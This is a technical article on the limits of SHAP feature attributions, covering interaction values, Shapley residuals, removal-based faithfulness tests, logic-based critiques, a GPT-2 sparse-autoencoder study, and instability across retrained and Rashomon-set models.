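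The same cancellation occurred in a decision tree trained to estimate the probability that an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one combination of the two, the estimate is 0.01, against a baseline of 0.24. Knowing the light level raises the estimate by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The SHAP value for light is the average of these two changes, −0.04.

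A SHAP value near zero can mean that the feature hardly matters, or that it has large effects that cancel out. Values far from zero can be ambiguous too. If the features are independent and average zero, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give each feature a SHAP value of 1 when all three features equal 1. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first model's prediction and 2 to the second's.

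The equal split is a convention. The −20 in the house example arises because the house is both large and far from the centre, and nothing in the model determines how much of it belongs to area. The shares are equal only because the symmetry axiom requires it. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 critique of Shapley-based explanations cites game theorists who consider linearity, the axiom that lets the joint term be divided on its own, much less innocuous than the other axioms.

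That critique also shows how uninformative equal shares can be. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if the model is x₁x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to x₂ doubles the prediction, while adding 0.1 to x₁ raises it by only 1%.

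### Interaction values

The obvious remedy is to report joint effects separately instead of dividing them. The Shapley interaction value of features i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ]

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain neither feature. The bracket measures how much the contribution of one feature changes once the other is known. For the house it is 230 − 260 − 190 + 200 = −20. Subtracting half of each pair's value from the SHAP values of its two members leaves +60 for area and −10 for distance. In the cancellation example, the same steps give +1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and −2 for the pair, so the zero no longer hides anything.

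Pair values have the same weakness, because they have to absorb interactions among three or more features. For example, a model might multiply three independent features that each average zero. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 1, all of it from the three-way interaction. The procedure above gives each pair +½ and each single feature −⅙. An analyst could easily mistake the −⅙ for a small negative effect that the feature has by itself. The Shapley–Taylor index instead gives each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0, and both sets of values add up to 1.

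### How many numbers are enough?

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) extends this to interactions of any size. An explanation of order k assigns a number to every set of up to k features. Order 1 gives the ordinary SHAP values, and order 2 adds values for pairs. At order n, where n is the number of features, every set has its own number, so no interaction has to be divided among smaller sets.

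If a model contains no interactions among more than k features, the marginal SHAP explanation of order k provably returns the model's terms exactly, however strongly the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP has the same guarantee only when the features are independent. Under these conditions the Shapley–Taylor index gives the same answer, so the choice between the methods matters only when the model contains interactions among more than k features.

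The cost of a higher order is the length of the output:

| Numbers for one prediction | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 10 | 20 |
| With pairs | 55 | 210 |
| With pairs and triples | 175 | 1,350 |
| Every set | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard functions, each made of a single interaction. With enough sampled rows, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects. Herren and colleagues adapt a method from Giles Hooker to check whether high orders are needed. It adds terms, starting with single features, until they account for a chosen share of the variance in the predictions. If that takes only single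 features and pairs, an explanation of order 2 loses little on average.

If a model is a sum of one-feature curves, all its interaction values are zero under marginal SHAP, and its ordinary SHAP values trace the curves, as section three showed. An analyst who can choose the model can therefore avoid the need for interaction values by fitting an additive one. On the four classification datasets that Bordt and von Luxburg tried, additive models did fairly well against more complicated ones, though on the harder datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Greater complexity did not reliably help. A nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong interactions and tended to do worse than the additive model.

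The loss in accuracy can be larger. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trained neural additive models, which fit a separate small network to each feature and add the outputs. On Californian house prices, the additive model had a predictive score of 0.76, against 0.84 for boosted trees. On data about the stability of an electrical grid, it scored 0.88, against 0.98 for an ordinary neural network. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use, but the comparison is quick, so it makes sense to run it before producing 210 numbers per prediction.

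### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose a shorter supplement, a single number per feature that measures how far the feature is from contributing the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. A large number indicates interactions that the feature's SHAP value doesn't show.

In the house example, area adds 60 when it arrives first and 40 when it arrives second. The four possible sets of known features can be drawn as the corners of a square, where each side is a step that adds one feature. The two sides that add area get its contributions, 60 and 40, and the two that add distance get 0. These numbers are inconsistent because going from the empty corner to the full one gives 60 if area comes first and 40 if distance does. The method uses least squares to find the closest consistent numbers. The area steps become 55 and 45, and the distance steps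 become −5 after area and +5 before it. Both routes now total 50 (55 − 5 and 5 + 45), which is area's SHAP value.

The residual is the list of differences between the original and the fitted numbers. Here each difference is 5 in size, so the residual's length is √(4 × 5²) = 10. With two features, the length is always half the size of the joint term. In the cancellation example, feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and a residual of 1. For the office, light has a SHAP value of −0.04 and a residual of 0.20, which is five times as large in size.

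With more features the square becomes a hypercube, and for ten features each residual is a list of 5,120 numbers. Kumar and colleagues report only each residual's norm, scaled to allow comparisons, so the output for n features is 2n numbers instead of n. The calculation still needs the whole value function, which limits it in practice to 20 or 30 features.

If a feature's residual under marginal SHAP is zero, the feature adds the same amount for the case at hand, whatever order the features are added in. A large residual doesn't identify the features involved, though residuals for groups can help. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual but the pair has a residual of zero, so they interact only with each other. Interaction values identify the interacting features more directly. Residuals seem most useful for picking out the SHAP values that need a closer look, and Kumar and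 colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

### When the features are also correlated

The equal-share formula still holds when features are correlated, but its terms may no longer describe interactions in the model. For any value function, each set of features can be given a term, called its Harsanyi dividend, by taking the set's value and subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets, starting from the empty set. These dividends always add up to the prediction, and Shapley's formula divides each one equally among the features in its set. Herren and colleagues note in a footnote that earlier versions of their paper did not distinguish these dividends from the functional ANOVA, which in this simple form requires independent features.

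The model f = 2x₁ − x₂ from section four, which has no interaction, shows the difference. With a correlation of 0.8 and both features at 1, the conditional value function is 1.2 when only area is known, 0.6 when only rooms is known and 1 when both are known, so the joint term is 1 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. This term reflects the overlap in the information the two features provide. The marginal joint term for this model is zero. Conditional residuals also mix correlation with interaction in this way.

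Charles Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007 generalised the functional ANOVA to dependent features. Their version requires each joint term to average zero once any smaller set of its features is known. A joint term then contains nothing that fewer features could express, and 2x₁ − x₂ again has no interaction. The terms still depend on the data, however. In f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, feature 2 has no term of its own if the features are independent. If they are standard normal with correlation r, it gets the curve

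f₂ = 2r/(1 + r²) × (x₂² − 1)

because the product of two features that rise and fall together behaves partly like a square. The same model therefore has different main effects in two populations.

Estimating this decomposition was long impractical. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates it for tree ensembles. The algorithm divides the feature space into cells along each tree's splits, assigns a coefficient to each piece of each term, and finds the coefficients by least squares. Bénard found that TreeSHAP's version of the terms was closely related but noisy, and that its main effects sometimes included part of the interactions.

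Ferrere and colleagues derive explicit building blocks for the terms of any model with continuous features, so the terms can be estimated by a regression on the model's predictions. On six datasets, terms for single features and pairs reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the predictions. Errors in individual cases can still be large. When 14% of the variance is missing, as for the boosted trees on Californian house prices, the typical error is more than a third of the standard deviation of the predictions. Missing variance can come from estimation error as well as from interactions among three or more features. The method recovered only 94% of the variance of the neural additive model for the same data, and because that model has no interactions, the other 6% must be estimation error. Ferrere and colleagues have not yet worked out how large such errors should be.

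Their theory also assumes that every combination of feature values within the data's range has some minimum probability density. The travel data with no child drivers would violate the equivalent condition for categories, and a table that lists distance in both kilometres and miles violates the density condition completely. There, a curve can move between the two distance columns without changing any prediction on real data, so the decomposition isn't unique.

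## Do the values describe what the model does?

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it agrees with what the model does. The definition is incomplete, because an attribution can agree with one aspect of a model's behaviour and disagree with another. In section one, the house of 140 square metres at 10 kilometres had SHAP values of +50 for area and −20 for distance, in thousands of euros. Someone might expect those values to match any of the other rows in this table:

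| Target | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at this house | +1 per m² | −6 per km |
| Loss from removing only this feature | +40 | −30 |
| Needed to guarantee the prediction? | Yes | Yes |
| Own term in the functional ANOVA | +60 | −10 |
| SHAP value | +50 | −20 |

The slopes have different units, so they can't rank the two features until someone decides how many square metres to compare with a kilometre. Sufficiency doesn't rank them either, because the prediction still varies with the other feature when only the area or only the distance is fixed.

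If a model is a sum of one-feature terms, those terms are the obvious target for the attributions, and marginal SHAP returns them, as section three showed. Removing a feature then changes the prediction by exactly its SHAP value. A model with a known additive formula is therefore a good check on the software. It can't be used to decide which target matters when features interact, because the removal effects, the terms and the SHAP values differ only when there are interactions.

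### Removal tests

Researchers often test faithfulness by removing features, in the simplest version one at a time, and recording how the prediction changes. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), the scores in a correct explanation should be proportional to those changes. The house's Shapley values, 50 and −20, fail this test because they are not proportional to the changes, 40 and −30. Yet those Shapley values are exact, so a poor test result can simply mean that the features interact.

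A deletion test removes features cumulatively. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the version for classifiers, and the steps for a regression model are much the same:

1. Rank the features by their attributions for the case.
2. Remove the top feature, for example by replacing it with its average, and record the new prediction.
3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none is left.
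4. Plot the predictions against the number of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

An explanation scores well if the curve falls steeply at the start. An insertion test instead starts with every feature missing and adds the top-ranked one first, and an explanation scores well if the prediction rises quickly.

Regression predictions have no natural zero, so *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) measures the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends. In the house example, the line runs from 200 to 230 and is at 215 halfway. Inserting the house's area first takes the prediction to 260, which is 45 above the line. Inserting distance first takes it to 190, which is 25 below. Ordering the features by SHAP value puts the house's area first, so that order scores higher than the reverse.

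In the insertion test, picking one of the two orders at random gives an average of 10 above the line, which looks like a small success. Random orders also average 10 above the line in the deletion test, but a lower curve is better there, so the same result counts as a failure. The paper proves that the two areas always cancel on average under random ordering, whereas either one alone may not average zero if features interact, which is a good reason to report both tests.

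Ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible score for additive models and for exponentials of additive models. For other models with interactions, another order may score higher. The paper says this doesn't mean the test or the Shapley value is wrong, because they weight the interactions differently.

### The test and the explainer can share a rule

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats a value function as a rule for removing features. A removal test also needs such a rule, and if it uses the explainer's rule, it partly checks the explainer against itself.

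One example is the model of area and rooms from section four, f = 2x₁ − x₂, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two features. For a house 0.5 standard deviations above average in area and 1.5 above in rooms, the prediction is −0.5. Marginal SHAP gives area +1 and rooms −1.5, so area ranks first by signed value. Conditional SHAP gives area −0.4 and rooms −0.1, so rooms ranks first. The table shows the prediction after the first step of an insertion test, where higher is better.

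| How the test fills in the missing feature | Area first | Rooms first |
|---|---|---|
| From all houses (marginal) | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| From houses that match the known feature (conditional) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP each do better when the test fills in removed features the same way they do. With two features, this always happens when the two methods rank the features differently, because the difference between the features' Shapley values equals the difference between the value function's outputs for each feature alone. The setup of the loan experiment in section four similarly determined which method did better.

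Experiments on image classifiers show how much the filling rule matters. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked several explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A good explainer should do well on both tests. When the tests replaced missing pixels with a fixed value, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. Filling each gap with a noisy estimate from neighbouring pixels made the rankings agree in the comparison the paper plots. Agreement makes a test more dependable, but it doesn't show that the filling rule suits the question.

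Retraining avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs. In ROAR, which *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) credits to Hooker and colleagues, the tester deletes the top-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on such inputs, but it isn't the model being explained. Accuracy may hardly fall when area is deleted, even if area determined the original predictions, because the new model can use rooms instead. ROAR therefore measures the information in the data more than the behavior of the original model. It also requires training a new model for every explainer, which takes a lot of computation.

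### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, used a removal test to argue against Shapley's equal weighting. For each feature, they compute the average change it makes when added first, when added second, and so on. The Shapley value is the plain average of these numbers. They argue that some positions may carry more information about the prediction than others, and propose choosing the weights to suit a goal the user specifies.

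The goal in WeightedSHAP is to recover a model's prediction from few features. The test ranks the features by the magnitude of their attributions and reveals them one at a time. At each step, it records the gap between the full prediction and the conditional expectation given the features revealed so far. The error score is the sum of these gaps. For a linear model with 100 features, each pair correlated at 0.6, the mean score was 1.65 for Shapley's weights, 1.49 for weights that count only a feature's contribution when it is added last, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP.

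WeightedSHAP picks the weights with the lowest error score from a list that includes Shapley's equal weights, so it could not score worse than SHAP in this comparison, as Kwon and Zou acknowledge. Their experiments with boosted trees on four regression datasets are more informative, because they also measured squared error against real outcomes, which the method had not optimised. WeightedSHAP reached a low error with fewer features by that measure too. But the ranking and the test used the same estimates of the conditional expectations, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

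The score is also a doubtful measure of influence. One of their two-feature examples is f = 1.5x₁ + x₂, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.6. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5 and the conditional SHAP values are +2.7 and −3.2, so feature 2 ranks first. Revealing only feature 2 gives an expected prediction of −3.8, which is off by 3.3, while revealing only feature 1 gives 2.1, which is off by 2.6. By this score, the Shapley ranking is wrong. But the expected prediction with neither feature revealed is 0, which is off by only 0.5, so revealing either feature alone makes the estimate worse. In this model, that is true in every case where the Shapley ranking loses.

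Values computed with unequal weights also lose additivity. For example, counting only last arrivals is the one-at-a-time procedure from section one, which left 20 thousand euros of the house's prediction unexplained. This may not matter to someone who only wants to rank the features, but a regression user who reads the values in euros needs additivity to interpret them.

### Removal scores and human judgement

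Even a sound removal test doesn't show whether a high-scoring explanation helps anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight formulations of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features. All the tasks were classification, using four public datasets about health, credit and income and one dataset of real card payments. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each review showed the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions. Participants judged whether the case was a risk and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

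The best formulation depended on the removal test. Replacing missing features with zero did best on deletion. A version that draws background cases only from those with model outputs in a chosen range did best on insertion but worse than most on deletion. Participants found both confusing. The odds of rating an explanation clear were 0.57 times the average formulation's for the zero baseline and 0.68 times for the restricted background. The odds were highest, at 1.52 times the average, for a version of marginal SHAP that draws each missing feature separately.

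No formulation reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those in the control condition, with standard errors of roughly 0.14 to 0.23, so moderate gains or losses remain possible. However, conditional SHAP raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, and two other formulations raised them by about 50%. People who become surer without becoming more accurate may rely on a model too much, a risk the researchers emphasise.

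The researchers attribute the differences to the formulations rather than to computation, because trained neural networks produced all the attributions in the same way. This explanation is less convincing for conditional SHAP, where the network's top feature matched that of a more careful calculation only 63% of the time. The study also measures usefulness, which is separate from faithfulness because an accurate description of a model can still fail to help someone catch fraud.

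### Features that cannot change the prediction

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang, Olivier Létoffé and their co-authors, who work on explanations based on formal logic, raise a more fundamental objection. Since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they have argued that even exact SHAP values can rank features wrongly. Their early examples were classifiers. In one from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value is irrelevant to the prediction by their definition.

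A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that needs all its features to be sufficient, and irrelevant otherwise. In regression, the prediction counts as unchanged if it moves by no more than a tolerance δ, which can be zero. It is never necessary to fix an irrelevant feature to keep the prediction, or to change one to alter the prediction.

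*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the tree predicts 1. If feature 1 is 0, it predicts 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when feature 2 is 0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the case to be explained has both features equal to 1.

| Known features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
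| None | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Knowing feature 1 guarantees a prediction of 1, so with a tolerance of zero, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. But feature 1 contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, and these cancel to give a SHAP value of 0, as in section five. Feature 2 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Correlation and sampling error can't explain this result, because the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

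In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) turn the tree into a family of models with a parameter α. When feature 1 is 0, the prediction is 1 + 2α or 1 − 6α, depending on feature 2. When feature 1 is 1, the prediction is always 1. For the input they explain, where feature 1 is 1, the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1 and α for feature 2. Feature 2 is irrelevant to that prediction, but increasing α can make its SHAP value arbitrarily large.

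A natural objection is that real regression models are usually smoother than this. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers it with continuous examples. (A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit to how fast its output can change as its inputs change.) One of them, with both features uniform between 0 and 2, simplifies to

f = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × s

where s depends on feature 2 and on whether feature 1 is above or below 1:

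| | x₂ up to 1 | x₂ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ up to 1 | s = 1 | s = 7x₂ − 6 |
| x₁ above 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 − x₂ |

Whenever x₁ is 1, the prediction is 1 and feature 2 has no effect. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the four expected predictions are the same as the tree's, so the SHAP values are again 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. These values don't match the slope either, since the prediction rises with feature 1 and does not change with feature 2. The group also argues that the problem can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

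### The repaired value functions

The critics don't object to Shapley's formula. They blame the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues proposed three replacements in the 2024 paper. One gives the share of inputs, among those that match the known features, whose prediction is similar to the case's. Another is 1 if the known features are sufficient and 0 if they are not. The last is 1 if changing only the features in the set can change the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For the tree, with a tolerance of zero, they give the following:

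| Features in the set | Share similar | Sufficient | Can change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value, feature 1** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value, feature 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for sufficiency and for changing the prediction provably give the same Shapley values in every model, and those values are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. The share of similar inputs has no such guarantee, but existing SHAP software can compute it with little extra effort. On six small decision trees from the group's earlier work, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while the version based on similar inputs never did.

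For regression, the repair has serious drawbacks. Values based on sufficiency are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They also ignore how much the prediction changes. Replacing the tree's 1.5 with a million would leave the values at 1 and 0. In a linear model such as 2x₁ + 0.001x₂, with a tolerance of zero, only fixing both features guarantees the prediction, so each gets ½ even though one coefficient is 2,000 times the other.

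A tolerance above zero fixes that example but makes the result depend on a number the analyst has to choose. In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance for the tree at 0.5. Their definition makes feature 2 relevant at that tolerance, because fixing it at 1 keeps the prediction between 1 and 1.5. A later overview by the same three researchers requires exact equality, which restores the intended answer. In the continuous model, moving feature 1 from 1 to 1.1 makes feature 2 relevant at a tolerance of zero but not at 0.1. The SHAP values there are about 0.19 and 0.26.

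The overview *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the sufficiency-based values by sampling feature orders. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This causes a problem for continuous features, because if no other house in the sample has an area of exactly 140.3 square metres, the area alone looks sufficient. *The Explanation Game* lets the user decide how close two values must be to count as the same, which adds another setting the user has to justify.

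The researchers compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 classification datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong given the iris result. Low overlap shows that the programs measure different things, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

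### How far the reply goes

Defenders of SHAP can reply that logical sufficiency and average contribution are different properties. In the tree, someone who learns only that feature 2 is 1 should raise their expectation of the output from 0.75 to 1.25, so the axioms don't require feature 2 to get a value of zero, just as they don't for the unused features in section four. In the family of models, feature 2 gets a large value only when α is large, and then it also has a large effect on the output for inputs where feature 1 is 0.

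The reply defends the mathematics. It also shows that the critics' language is circular, because they define a misleading score as one that disagrees with relevance. Their examples prove that SHAP doesn't measure relevance, but this is an error only if SHAP is supposed to measure it.

Some of SHAP's advocates have suggested that its values show which features affect an individual prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work saying that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one for the case at hand, not an average over cases that differ from it. Someone who wanted to change the tree's output and trusted the SHAP values would try feature 2, which cannot change it, and ignore feature 1, which can. The values are wrong for that purpose, whatever axioms they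 satisfy, and running the model with each feature changed would give the right answer immediately.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. The critics built their regression examples to show that the problem can occur, and the 43 failures in 112 cases come from trees they designed for the same purpose. The proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't give an error rate for trained regression models.

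### Direction inside a language model

Interventions can test direction as well as importance. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained a logistic regression on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to explain its log-odds. They then increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured whether this made "wonderful" more likely than "awful" as the next word.

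They averaged each feature's SHAP values over many sentences and compared the averages with the measured effects. The magnitudes had a weak but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.26. The signed values had a correlation of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The regression's raw coefficients matched the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41. With a small neural network in place of the logistic regression, SHAP's correlations were 0.28 for magnitude and −0.16 for direction, the latter again not significant.

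The failure on direction sounds worse than it is. For a linear model, the average SHAP value of a feature is

coefficient × (average in the explained sentences − average in the background)

Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. Multiplying the coefficient by this difference therefore gives a value with an arbitrary sign. The signed averages in section one cancelled to zero for the same reason. This result is strong evidence against averaging signed SHAP values, but little evidence about the values for single sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared single-sentence values with the effects of switching features off in the same sentence, the correlation for direction was positive but small, about 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.10 for the neural network.

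SHAP explained the classifier, but the interventions acted on the language model. SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail this test if the classifier relied on features that the language model doesn't use to choose its next word. A low correlation therefore can't show whether the problem lies in SHAP or in the classifier. The researchers chose this design because people usually study the classifier's features to learn about the language model.

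They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they appended a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it scored 0.52. For the neural network, the magnitudes from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none of the three methods predicted the direction of the measured effects, so agreement between explainers could not replace these checks. These results come from one small model, one layer and one sentiment task, and 116 features are too few to rule out a modest relationship that the tests missed.

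## Do the values survive retraining the model?

Each attribution describes one fitted model. If analysts retrain the model on new data, with a changed setting, or just with a different random seed, the new model may predict about as well but have quite different attributions. This is a serious problem for someone using the attributions to learn which features go with higher prices, though it may not matter to someone auditing the model in use today.

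### Two models with nearly the same predictions

Suppose feature 1 is a house's floor area according to the land register, and feature 2 is its floor area according to the seller's advertisement. Both are standardised, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Here are two models:

f = x₁ + x₂

g = 3x₁ − x₂

The predictions of f have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.99 = 3.98. The difference between the models, g − f = 2(x₁ − x₂), has a variance of 4 × (2 − 2 × 0.99) = 0.08, because the two areas almost cancel. If actual prices equal x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1, f accounts for 80% of the variance in prices and g for 78%.

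For a house with both features at 1, both models predict 2. The attributions are these:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, f | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal SHAP, g | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP, f | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP, g | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2 |

Marginal SHAP gives feature 2 a value of +1 in one model and −1 in the other. Both values are correct, because f adds feature 2 and g subtracts it. But an analyst who trained only one of these models would have no reason to suspect that an almost equally accurate model gives the feature the opposite sign.

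Conditional SHAP uses only houses that could exist, and the two models nearly agree on those. The expected prediction is 1.99 under f and 1.97 under g if only feature 2 is known, and 1.99 and 2.01 if only feature 1 is known. Marginal SHAP also uses combinations such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, for which f predicts 0 and g predicts 4. The gap between the two areas has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the gap of 2 in this combination is 14 standard deviations. Over all houses, the root-mean-square difference between the models' values for feature 2 is 2 under marginal SHAP and 0.14 under conditional SHAP.

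Even with conditional SHAP, retraining can change the sign of a value close to zero or the order of two nearly equal values. For example, the model −x₁ + 3x₂ is as accurate as g, but its conditional values for this house are 0.98 and 1.02, so feature 2 now ranks first.

Ordinary retraining can produce a model like g if there is little data. Least squares estimates the coefficient of feature 2 with a standard error of about σ/√(n(1 − r²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of houses and r the correlation. With 50 houses and σ = 1, the standard error is 1.0, so a coefficient whose true value is 1 comes out negative in about 16% of samples. With 5,000 houses, the standard error is 0.1 and the estimate is almost never negative.

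### Signs that all good models share

The statistician Leo Breiman gave this problem the name "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance. For most kinds of model, nobody can list its members. Linear regression is an exception, because its squared error is a quadratic function of the coefficients. If ŵ is the vector of least-squares coefficients and A is the matrix of average products of the features, the set contains every w for which

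(w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ) ≤ e

where e is the extra error allowed above the minimum. This region is an ellipsoid. With the two floor areas, it is an ellipse centred on the coefficients (1, 1) and about 14 times as long as it is wide. Its long axis runs in the direction that raises one coefficient and lowers the other by the same amount, which hardly affects the predictions. With e = 0.08, the coefficients of g, (3, −1), lie exactly on the edge.

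Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use this geometry to find which statements about attributions hold for every model in the set. A marginal SHAP value in a linear model is itself a weighted sum of the coefficients, aᵀw, so its lowest and highest values over the ellipsoid have a formula:

aᵀŵ ± √(e × aᵀA⁻¹a)

For feature 2 at x₂ = 1, this becomes 1 ± √(e/(1 − r²)), or about −1 to +3 when e is 0.08. The whole range is positive only if e is below 1 − r², or 0.0199. That threshold is also the error added by deleting feature 2 and refitting the model. So in a linear regression, the sign of a feature's attribution can differ between models within the tolerance exactly when the analyst could delete the feature, refit, and stay within the tolerance.

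The method has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance.
2. Check that every model in the set puts the prediction on the same side of its baseline. If some put it above and others below, there is no common difference to explain.
3. Calculate the range of each feature's attribution, and keep the feature only if the whole range has one sign.
4. Rank one kept feature above another only if its attribution is larger in magnitude in every model.

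The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

Laberge and colleagues applied this to the sale prices of 1,446 houses. They expected correlated features to make the problem worse, so they kept only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, which left 15 numerical features. They then fitted an additive model with flexible curves for four of the features, including garage area. They allowed an extra error of $200 on houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000.

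For the cheapest house, which has no garage, the best-fitting model gives garage area a clearly negative attribution. Some models in the Rashomon set give it a positive one, even though correlated features had been removed, so the method drops the feature. For another house, with a very large garage and the third-highest price in the data, all the models give garage area a positive attribution. Agreement on the sign can depend on the house because the models fit a curve to garage area, and some parts of a curve affect the fit more than others. If garage area had a single coefficient, the models would agree on the sign either for every house or for none, apart from houses with exactly the average garage area.

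The tolerance allowed only a small increase in average error, but single predictions could still change a lot. Predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000 across the set.

The method also works for models fitted with a penalty, if the penalty counts towards the error. Laberge and colleagues used such models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores people arrested in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race had a positive Integrated Gradients attribution, so it accounted for part of the difference in scores. But some models with a penalised error no more than 2% higher gave race a negative attribution. Age kept its positive attribution and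 remained the most important feature. The positive value for race in the best-fitting model was therefore weak evidence that COMPAS gives Black people higher scores because of their race. The results don't show that COMPAS ignores race either, because the imitations used seven features and the real program uses 137.

Requiring every model to agree is a strict test. The ellipsoid contains models that retraining is unlikely to produce, and a single one that disagrees is enough to remove a sign. With 5,000 houses, for example, g is still within the tolerance of 0.08, even though retraining would almost never produce it. A lost sign therefore means that a reversal is possible at that level of error, not that it is common. For random forests, the test can be too lenient because the method searches only part of the Rashomon set. A sign can pass and still be reversed in a good forest outside that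 part.

### First-chosen features in boosted trees

Boosted trees add another source of instability. Boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose area and rooms carry nearly the same information, and the first tree happens to split on area. This split removes part of what both features can explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the remaining errors still fit area slightly better than rooms, so later trees also tend to split on area. Over hundreds of trees, a nearly arbitrary first choice can give area most of the credit. Letting each tree use only a random subset of the features weakens this advantage but does not remove it.

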